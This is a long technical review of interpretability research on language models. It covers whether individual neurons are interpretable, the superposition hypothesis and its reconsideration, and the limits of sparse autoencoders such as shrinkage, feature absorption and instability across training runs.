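Arora and colleagues then examined how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These neurons fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. For five of the six groups, scaling the activations changed the model's top prediction in a way that fitted the group's label. In most of the 50 questions of this kind, adjusting a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

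This is strong evidence for the weak form of the assumption, at least on these tasks. It is much weaker evidence for the strong form, because the 23 neurons were a hand-picked minority and a small circuit can still contain polysemantic neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledged that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to read easily.

### Removing the weak activations

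In November 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a wider test of neurons in Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the chosen experts to zero. This left 320 of 4,096 neurons active in each layer, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 percent.

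A model could run on a few neurons that are all impossible to understand, so they also tested whether the neurons had clear meanings. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one with far more causal influence than the rest. AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from switching a neuron off. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

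The 95 percent figure is easier to reach than it sounds. Random text rarely resembles the text that activates a particular neuron, so even an overly broad description could do well. The simulation result is harder to achieve with a vague description, but it applies only where activations are high. Tigges and colleagues state that they do not claim every neuron means one thing, and they report that some are polysemantic.

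All of their sparsity figures came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their loss from rising by more than the same 2.9 percent. In all four families of models without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number grew about sixfold in the Qwen3 family and only 1.4-fold in Granite.

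The falling share suggests that large models divide work more finely among their neurons. But anyone trying to explain a whole prediction has to account for every neuron involved, and nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for each token. The fixed limit makes the comparison slightly stricter for larger models, because they usually start with a lower loss, and 2.9 percent of it is a smaller amount.

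The same study qualifies Goodfire's figure in two ways. First, besides the experts the router selects, the Qwen model has a shared expert that handles every token, which Goodfire left untouched. When its neurons are counted, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered the share needed to 12 percent, still well above 7.8 percent. Second, in two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens by similarity made the neurons look almost as selective. This may not apply to the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, and inneratom-ai has not yet checked.

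### Whether another unit works better

An understandable neuron can still be a worse unit than some alternative. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. A few components accounted for much of the variation and strongly affected what the network did, and participants in a user study found the most important components significantly easier to interpret than the most important neurons. The comparison is direct, but AlexNet is much older than the models in the 2026 studies and very different in design, so the result may not carry over to them.

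For language models, *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) proposes a unit between the neuron and the dictionary entry. The method finds small groups of neurons that are active together and tracks which inputs activate each group. Adjusting these groups steered Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 better than sparse autoencoders did. The same neurons also appeared in several groups with related meanings, which fits the weak form better than the strong one.

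The best unit can also vary with the task. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without training examples. Neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A safety team might therefore use neurons to look for a problem that nobody has labelled, but would have little reason to choose them as detectors if it had plenty of labelled data. For steering models, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

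### Why the figures are so far apart

The table compares two of the 2023 results with two from 2026. The third row comes from Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay Goodfire published a few weeks before the paper by Tigges and colleagues.

| Study | Model | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | Small one-layer model | A person's rating of a neuron, from 0 to 14 | Median of 0 |
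| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Neurons whose description captures over half of the variation | 1.7 percent |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90 percent |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Accuracy in predicting firing, against random text | 95 percent |

No two rows measure the same thing, so the last column can't be read as a trend. The models differ in design as well as size. Newer ones often multiply two signals inside each neuron, and mixture-of-experts models use only a few of their experts at a time. Arora and colleagues suggest that such changes favour sparse activations. This could explain why newer models have clearer neurons even though, with the 2023 tools, larger models of the same design scored worse than smaller ones.

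The tools have changed at least as much. In 2023 GPT-4 described a neuron from a selection of passages, whereas Goodfire's agents can guess what a neuron does, write new text to test the guess, and revise the description. Running those agents on GPT-2 XL would help to determine how much of the improvement comes from the tools and how much from neurons that are easier to describe.

Researchers also choose how much of a neuron's activity to describe. According to Tigges and colleagues, neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Descriptions that focus on these extremes leave out the middle 94 percent of activations. One neuron in Cammarata's essay fires most strongly for the *Titanic* and more weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, so it has a single meaning only if its weaker activations are ignored. Ignoring them is reasonable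 if the model hardly depends on them, as the 2.9 percent result suggests, but a small average loss could hide a large effect on rare inputs.

The count also depends on what a researcher accepts as one concept. The dog-head neuron of 2020 counted as having one meaning because its two cases are both dog heads. The "John" neuron has one meaning if judged by the token it adds, but two if judged by the subject of the text. Cammarata treats each pole, the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, as a separate unit. A neuron that does one job when positive and another when negative therefore counts as two successes, though it would count as a failure under the strong form of the assumption.

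Finally, the result can depend on the text used to test the neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents Goodfire had used, and proposed testing neurons on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and puzzles whose rules appear only in the prompt. The post contains no experiments, but it raises the same problem that neuron 221 illustrated five years earlier. This problem matters most for safety work, where the inputs of interest are often unlike ordinary text.

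### From neurons to features and back

Researchers moved away from single neurons gradually. In 2020 Olah and his co-authors defined features as directions but mostly studied neurons. In an informal note from 2022, Olah compared a neural network to a compiled computer program, and his table listed both units in one cell, "Neuron / Feature Direction", as the counterpart of a program's variable. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI tried to describe every neuron in a model, while the group at Anthropic turned to learned dictionaries. Shone and Dunlap observe that by 2026 few interpretability tools used neurons.

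Researchers made this first change openly. *Zoom In* described the problem with neurons and the hope of replacing them with purer units, and the 2023 papers reported the poor scores. Shone and Dunlap list the published findings that drove researchers away: neurons fire on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change between layers, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Researchers mainly attributed the mixed neurons to superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons.

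The habit of checking neurons did fade without much discussion. Arora and colleagues point out that recent work on circuits had not used MLP activations as a baseline, so nobody knew how much the learned features had improved on them. Their example is the 2025 circuit-tracing paper by Ameisen and colleagues, which included a comparison with neurons but chose the neurons by the size of their activations. It did not report the closest comparison, running the same gradient-based tracing with neurons in place of the learned features. Omitting that comparison is not as serious as giving up an assumption, but it kept the field from finding out sooner whether the switch from neurons to learned features was still justified.

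Researchers have also argued openly for returning to neurons. One of them, Nick Cammarata, co-wrote both *Zoom In* and the Goodfire paper, and had the initial idea for OpenAI's neuron descriptions. In his essay he writes that much of the field, himself included, misread the early evidence against neurons, which is a plainer reversal than most in this history.

Both changes would have been easier to judge if someone had written down in advance what evidence would justify reversing them. Olah and colleagues did discuss how their claims about circuits could be proved wrong, writing that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change. They set no comparable test for the choice of unit, such as the share of polysemantic neurons that would make neurons unusable, or the score at which neurons in a later model should be reconsidered. The 2023 results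 were an obvious occasion to set one, since better describers were already producing better scores. Someone may have proposed a test in a talk or a forum thread, but none became a shared standard.

Tigges and colleagues list three ways in which neurons could have failed as units of meaning: they might rarely have identifiable roles, they might fire strongly on inputs that no short description covers, or they might resist descriptions precise enough to predict their activity. But they published the list together with the results and gave no numerical thresholds. Arora and colleagues recommended that every future dictionary method include a comparison with neurons. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90 percent estimate, but has not named a figure that would refute it. Cammarata notes that the estimate depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts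 as one thing, so unless both sides agree on those definitions first, he could attribute a much lower result to different definitions.

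## Superposition as the reason for leaving neurons

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. If it is true, training normally produces neurons that respond to several unrelated features, and better labels will not change that. Researchers accepted this explanation largely because of experiments on very small artificial networks. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped find the best-known example in a real network, wrote that he had misread that example.

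### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose part of a network produces only two numbers but has to record three features of a text: whether it mentions tennis, cheese or volcanoes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks on problems of this kind. One solution they found is a triangle, in which each feature has an arrow of length 1 and the arrows point 120 degrees apart:

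$$w_1 = (1, 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

Let $x_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is not. The network stores a text as $h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3$, which is only two numbers. To read feature $i$ back, it takes the dot product of $h$ and $w_i$ and replaces a negative result with zero. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5, so the reading is

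$$\hat{x}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} x_j\Big).$$

| Topics in the text | Before the ReLU (tennis, cheese, volcanoes) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Tennis and cheese | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When a text has one topic, the ReLU removes the interference completely. With two topics, both readings fall to half their correct values. With three, the arrows cancel and the network records nothing.

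A network could instead give tennis and cheese perpendicular arrows, read both perfectly and ignore volcanoes. It would then be wrong about every text that mentions a volcano, which is a share $p$ of all texts if each feature is present independently with probability $p$. The triangle is wrong only when two or more features occur together, which happens in a share $3p^2 - 2p^3$ of texts. When $p$ is 1 percent, the triangle fails on about 0.03 percent of texts and the perpendicular arrows on 1 percent. When $p$ is above one half, the triangle fails more often, so superposition is worthwhile only when features are fairly rare.

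Elhage and colleagues let training arrange the arrows. Their networks computed $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, where the columns of $W$ are the arrows. Training adjusted $W$ and $b$ to make $x'$ as close as possible to $x$, with more weight on the more important features. In one experiment, a network had five features and two dimensions. When all the features were always present, it kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them in two opposing pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five in a pentagon. The researchers also found that features move into superposition abruptly, and that a network can do at least some kinds of computation on features stored this way.

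Large networks have much more room for superposition, because a space with $d$ dimensions has only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$.

The first number in $h$ is 1 for tennis and −0.5 for both cheese and volcanoes, so on its own it looks much like a polysemantic neuron. But the main toy model applies its ReLU when it reads the features back, not to the two stored numbers, so those numbers are more like coordinates of the residual stream than MLP neurons.

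### Other reasons a neuron can look mixed

Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one explanation for it. Under this explanation, features are directions, and the network has more features than dimensions. A neuron can also look polysemantic for other reasons.

- The features may be rotated. Suppose one neuron outputs "French plus tennis" and another outputs "French minus tennis". Both look mixed, but half their sum is exactly "French" and half their difference is exactly "tennis". Two neurons hold two features, so nothing has to overlap.
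- The neuron may stand for a property that many things share. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separated superposition from composition, in which a network describes something by combining several independent properties. A neuron for "red" fires on tomatoes, fire engines and stop signs, and looks mixed to anyone who expects it to stand for an object.
- People may not recognise the concept. A neuron that tracks entropy responds both when a gas heats up and when two cold gases mix, which would puzzle a researcher who had never studied thermodynamics.
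- Features may not be simple directions. In the image classifier InceptionV1, scaling up the activations of one layer can change what later layers detect, although the direction stays the same.
- Training may have settled on an imperfect solution. Small networks sometimes end up with mixed neurons even on problems they could solve perfectly with one job per neuron.

Superposition, unlike polysemanticity, requires more features than neurons. Researchers and funders often used the two words as synonyms, which made it easy to mistake every new polysemantic neuron for more evidence of superposition.

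### From mixed neurons to a second model

Superposition became a reason to leave neurons through an argument with four steps:

1. Many neurons respond to things that have nothing in common.
2. They do so because the network stores more features than it has neurons, in superposition.
3. The mixture in each neuron is therefore arbitrary, and nobody can learn what the network represents by reading neurons one at a time.
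4. Researchers therefore need to train a second model on the network's activations to separate the features.

Tigges and colleagues give much the same sequence in their short history of how the field came to use learned dictionaries.

The first step has the best evidence, which comes from real networks, including InceptionV1 and GPT-2 XL. Even researchers who defend neurons as units of analysis accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

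The evidence for the second step came mostly from toy models. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which presented these models, said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". It described comparing the models' predictions with observations of polysemantic neurons as the best check. This is a weak check because the other explanations also predict polysemantic neurons. In 2023 researchers trained simple classifiers on small groups of neurons in the Pythia family of language models, and found groups of polysemantic neurons from which a classifier could recover a concept cleanly. That fits superposition, but rotated features would give the same result. Better evidence would be a network that spreads a feature over unrelated neurons and later reads it back.

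The third step depends on how freely a network can arrange its features. In the triangle, the network is completely free, because rotating all three arrows by the same angle changes the stored numbers but none of the readings. Cammarata compares the supposed result to a knot that the network could have folded in many almost equally good ways, so the things a neuron groups together reveal almost nothing. But the network has less freedom with MLP neurons, because rotating the directions would change which signals each neuron's nonlinear function blocks.

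The fourth step was already guiding research by 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) split an MLP layer into more features than it had neurons because they believed the layer probably used superposition. The next year, Anthropic's researchers studied a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They based this work on the ideas that features are directions and that networks store them in superposition, which they still called hypotheses. A method designed to produce a long list of directions is a poor test of either hypothesis, since it will produce one whether or not they are true.

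Superposition also fails if features are not directions. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this with steering vectors, lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. He trained one vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. If a direction stood for one concept, adding more of it should only have strengthened the same effect. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task but together steered towards an unrelated one.

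Hewitt trained his vectors to behave like this, so the features a model ordinarily uses may not behave the same way. His results still show that a model can process a direction in very complicated ways. He acknowledges that steering by addition and linear probes both work well, but he advises researchers to rely on strong evaluations rather than on the idea that features are directions.

### A car hidden among dogs

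In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found what looked like the missing evidence from a real network. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, and in the next layer the car feature seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, and that later neurons could read it back. This would have been an example of the triangle in a real network. They presented it in *Zoom In* in 2020 as their example of superposition.

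In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata writes that no later neuron reads that combination. He now thinks the network was generalising and combining features in the ordinary way. He and Olah published only one such circuit. He never saw another, and as far as he knows, nobody else has published one.

This is the strongest part of his case. InceptionV1's weights are public, so anyone can check whether a later neuron uses the combination, and could have done so in 2020. If he is right, superposition loses its best-known example among the neurons of a real network. Superposition may still occur there, but the second step of the argument would rest mainly on toy models.

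Cammarata has also reconsidered the famous InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars. He now believes it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. If so, the neuron responds to a single concept that people failed to recognise.

### The retrained image model

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. He found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He attributes the original difficulty to a design that overloaded the later layers, and to weak tools that made them look even less interpretable than they were.

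He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, neurons in smaller networks should combine more unrelated things. Instead, they represented broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. This comparison is more informative than the 99 percent figure because the two explanations predict different results.

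The retrained network shows that an interpretable network can do the same task, so the original didn't have to be so hard to interpret. It doesn't necessarily show what made the original hard to interpret. A believer in superposition could reply that the new design left more room for features. Ratings of interpretability can also be too generous. In the 2021 study of BERT, annotators found patterns in most of the random directions they saw, so the 99 percent would mean more if compared with ratings of random directions from the same layer.

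Cammarata's main explanation for the remaining apparent mixing is what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects as it trains. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but its history shows how these are connected. He also retrained the original InceptionV1 design, followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, and reports that they were starting to respond to related things.

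A chain of small, reasonable steps can connect almost any two concepts, which is a problem for this explanation. It would be much more convincing if researchers could use it to predict, partway through training, which concept a neuron will start responding to next.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Based on a preliminary audit, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

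These figures depend on his definitions, as he acknowledges. He examined some sets more closely, looking at strong activations, and found that about 97 percent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small. The tools also made mistakes. One tool used only the text before a token and assigned apparently unrelated functions to the *Titanic* neuron, which was often detecting that "boat" came next.

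Cammarata says he once removed the overall score but restored it because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number. He asks readers to treat the score as a broad indication and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis, but its title includes neither qualification.

### Praise and objections

The essay spread far beyond the field. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it and that a prominent researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history". Specialists were less enthusiastic, and *Media Monitor* repeats three objections from the *MIT Technology Review* article.

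Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. "Hunch" fairly describes the audit of Qwen3-32B, which is preliminary and depends on disputed definitions, but not the claim about the car circuit, which is specific and easy to check.

Jacob Hilton of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure is far lower than Cammarata's 90 percent because the two measure different things. Knowing a neuron's main function is like knowing what one word means in a long book. To explain a prediction, a researcher must also work out how the neurons interact, and inneratom-ai found that a large model can need hundreds of thousands of them for a single token.

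Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. As *Media Monitor* reports them, these objections are about how much follows if Cammarata is right, and none is a defense of the car circuit as an example of superposition.

Cammarata conceded part of this, telling the magazine that some people had taken his claims too far and that he was not offering a full solution. He also said that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter. This last point is a large concession, because many researchers moved from neurons to directions in the belief that networks store features in combinations of neurons.

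### Superposition in the residual stream

Even if superposition is real, it could be a poor reason to give up on neurons, because it may occur only in other parts of the model. Linsefors expects something like it in a transformer's residual stream but not in its MLP neurons, and gives four reasons.

The residual stream has a much greater need for compression than the MLP neurons do. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total, write to a stream with only 4,096 coordinates. That is 112 neurons for every coordinate, before counting anything the attention heads write.

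Noise is another reason to doubt that models use superposition everywhere. In the triangle, two active features halve each other's readings. If a model used superposition everywhere, each layer would compute with errors like these and pass new ones on. Linsefors has studied toy models of this kind of computation and believes the interference would be too great. A model could use some of its capacity to correct the errors, but she thinks this would probably not be worthwhile.

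Her remaining reason is a result from a trained model. Goodfire's VPD method, which splits a model's parameters into separate working parts, found fewer active parts in the MLPs than neurons. If the neurons performed many more functions than there are neurons, one would expect VPD to find more parts than neurons. This evidence is only as reliable as VPD, which might miss parts or merge them.

Linsefors limits her claim to well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything. She presents all this as her current belief and adds that she doesn't find superposition a very useful concept in practice.

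If she is right, the four-step argument fails for MLP neurons but may still hold for the residual stream. Anthropic's 2023 dictionary split up the activations of MLP neurons, where she thinks there was little superposition to undo. The dictionaries Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet a year later used the residual stream, where she expects a lot.

### A quiet adoption and an open reversal

Researchers adopted superposition more quietly than Cammarata abandoned it. Elhage and colleagues stated their doubts about real networks in their paper, and *Zoom In* offered a single circuit. Later researchers based much of their work on the hypothesis, but did not announce that anyone had confirmed it or publish a second circuit. Polysemantic neurons were easy to find, and if each one looked like further confirmation, looking for a second circuit would not have seemed urgent.

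Cammarata names the circuit and explains why he and Olah were wrong about it, so he has announced his own change of view. He cannot speak for Olah, who found the circuit with him and also co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*. It is also unclear from the essay whether his employer, Goodfire, has changed its position. In an earlier interview, presented in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, discussed breakthrough results in resolving superposition with sparse autoencoders. Goodfire has since published an essay arguing that networks don't need this kind of untangling.

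The reversal was public and specific, so other researchers could respond quickly, and inneratom-ai did by the end of November. But Cammarata's new account also depends heavily on one image model and on his own judgement of which neurons make sense. Researchers outside Goodfire could test it by retraining InceptionV1 and asking people to rate its neurons alongside random directions, without telling them which are which.

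## Dictionary learning and the search for a model's true features

If a network stores its features in overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions. Since 2023 most have used the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Two papers brought SAEs to language models, one by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and the other titled *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). According to the second paper's title, SAEs find features that people can understand. Many researchers also hoped for something stronger, that the entries of a large enough dictionary would be the features the model itself computes with. Several teams have since tested this directly, and some of the people who developed and promoted SAEs helped publish the evidence against it.

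### From an activation to a short list

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that represents an activation as a short list of features and then approximately reconstructs the activation from that list. Researchers train the SAE on millions of activations $h$ from one place in a language model, such as the residual stream after a middle layer.

1. The encoder multiplies $h$ by a matrix, adds a bias and replaces negative results with zero. The result is a list $z$ with one number for each latent, and there are usually many times more latents than numbers in $h$.
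2. Most of the numbers in $z$ should be zero, which is why $z$ is called a sparse code. The few latents with positive numbers are the active ones.
3. The decoder gives each latent a fixed direction $d_i$. It multiplies each direction by the latent's number, adds up the results and adds another bias to produce a reconstruction $\hat h$.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to keep two things small: the squared error of the reconstruction and the sum of the numbers in the code, known as the L1 penalty.

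In symbols,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad L = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Suppose an activation consists of 3 units of a "tennis" direction and 1.2 units of a "French" direction at right angles to it, and the code contains 3 for tennis and 1 for French. The reconstruction is off by 0.2, so the squared error is 0.04. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 × (3 + 1) = 0.04, and the total loss is 0.08.

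Training also keeps every direction $d_i$ at length 1. Without this rule, the SAE could halve all the numbers in the code and double all the directions, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Real SAEs are much larger. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B, each consisting of 2,304 numbers, and aimed for between 80 and 320 active latents per token. After training, researchers label the latents much as they label neurons.

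### Five assumptions

An SAE can compress activations well without revealing anything about how the model works. To treat its latents as the model's own features, researchers have to assume that:

1. each feature is one-dimensional, so a single number gives its strength;
2. each feature is linearly readable, so a weighted sum of the activation gives roughly that number;
3. the features add up to the activation, each contributing its direction multiplied by its strength;
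4. there is one correct list of features;
5. the sparsest accurate reconstruction uses that list.

The third assumption doesn't follow from the first two. Suppose a layer describes fruit with two numbers, sweetness and redness, and represents a strawberry as 0.8 of one and 0.6 of the other. One later part of the model reads sweetness, and another responds to the exact combination that means strawberry. Sweetness, redness and strawberry are all features the model uses, and a weighted sum of the two numbers recovers each of them. But sweetness and redness already account for the whole activation, and so does strawberry on its own. Adding all three at full strength gives an activation twice as large as the real one. An SAE must use one of the two descriptions or a mixture of them, and either way it misrepresents something the model does.

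Researchers put the fourth and fifth assumptions in writing, though usually as hopes. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) credits Bricken and colleagues with the conjecture that a large enough dictionary might identify a set of "true features". *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) quotes an earlier hope, from *Toy Models of Superposition*, that researchers could "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". With a complete list, someone could in principle check that a model contains nothing dangerous.

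### How the penalty changes the answer

The L1 penalty causes errors even when all the other assumptions hold. Suppose a feature is present with strength 1 and the SAE has learned its direction perfectly. If the latent's activation is $a$ and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the loss is

$$(1-a)^2 + 0.2a.$$

The correct value, $a = 1$, gives a loss of 0.2. But $a = 0.9$ gives 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, the lowest possible loss, so the SAE learns $a = 0.9$. This error is called shrinkage. It subtracts the same 0.1 from strong and weak features alike, so any feature with a strength of 0.1 or less disappears.

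Shrinkage makes the numbers in the code too small, which researchers can partly correct. A second error, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*, changes what the latents mean. It occurs when a specific feature implies a general one, as the word "short" implies the property of starting with S.

Suppose these two features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present with strength 1. If the SAE has one latent for each, both must activate at 1 on the word "short", so the code sums to 2. The SAE can instead learn a merged latent that points halfway between the two directions. The sum of the directions has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the merged latent alone can rebuild the activation exactly by activating at $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The "starts with S" latent still activates on other words beginning with S, but not on "short".

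If the general feature is present in 25 percent of inputs and the specific one in 5 percent, the code's average sum is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 with separate latents. With absorption, the sum is 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41, or about 0.27. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so training leads to absorption because its sum is lower. Chanin and colleagues used these frequencies in an artificial dataset with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE learned a merged latent, and the general latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

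The researchers found the same pattern in a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One latent looked like a good detector of words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short", and a latent for the word "short" activated instead. Switching off the "short" latent made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the part of the latent's direction that meant "starts with S". The "short" latent was therefore carrying the spelling information in place of the S latent.

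Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. The study's measure probably misses some absorption, because it counts only cases in which the general latent doesn't activate at all and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. First letters are also unusually easy to study, because anyone can check the right answer for every word. For a concept such as deception, nobody has a complete list of cases to check a latent against.

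Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) had described a related problem. The researchers found it easier to check that a concept was present when a latent fired than to check that the latent fired whenever the concept was present. When they tried the second check, they found some evidence that several latents together cover a broad topic, but they were unsure whether this explained every case where the concept was present and the latent didn't fire.

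### Training the same SAE twice

If there is one correct list and sparsity finds it, two SAEs trained on the same data should find the same list. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random numbers from which training started. They then paired each latent in one SAE with its closest available match in the other. They counted a latent as shared if the encoder and the decoder both led to the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

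Separate SAE training runs shared only 42 percent of their latents for a small model, Pythia 160M, and 30 percent for Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had about 131,000 latents. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared latents had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run probably misses many interpretable latents.

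The overlap was greater for older SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, a newer kind that allows only a fixed number of active latents. Earlier researchers had found more than 90 percent agreement between SAEs trained on GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries and the L1 penalty. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training, so some of the disagreement may come from SAEs that were not trained for long enough.

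Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent in one SAE reappeared in the others. The average was about 75 percent, much higher than in the earlier study, though the model was different and the dictionary had only 16,384 latents. Most latents reappeared in nearly all of the other SAEs or in almost none.

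The latents that rarely reappeared also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of these unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for how rarely they fired, but this did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Many of the unstable latents responded to superficial patterns such as word fragments or punctuation. Together, they covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run, so the SAEs seem to have found the same region but divided it differently.

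This is good evidence that the disagreement isn't just noise. The disagreement is still evidence against one correct list of features, because anyone who names the latents of a single SAE is relying on one of many possible divisions. A latent with little average effect could also matter a great deal on the rare inputs where it fires.

More training data helps stabilize the set of features an SAE finds, but the SAE reconstructs activations well long before that set stabilizes. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on fewer activations with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 percent of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent after 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference,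 and the language model's descriptions of their latents were sometimes more accurate than those for the reference.

They also proved that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will eventually learn the same latents if four conditions hold. One condition is that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same features, so the proof assumes the uniqueness that researchers had hoped to demonstrate with SAEs.

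Agreement between runs would not show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had recovered a model's true concepts, because every run could make the same mistake. Feature absorption could be such a mistake, since it lowers the sparsity penalty that SAEs are trained to minimize. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls stability a prerequisite. Researchers can test stability by comparing runs, but they can't test whether an SAE has recovered the true concepts without already knowing them.

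### Larger dictionaries

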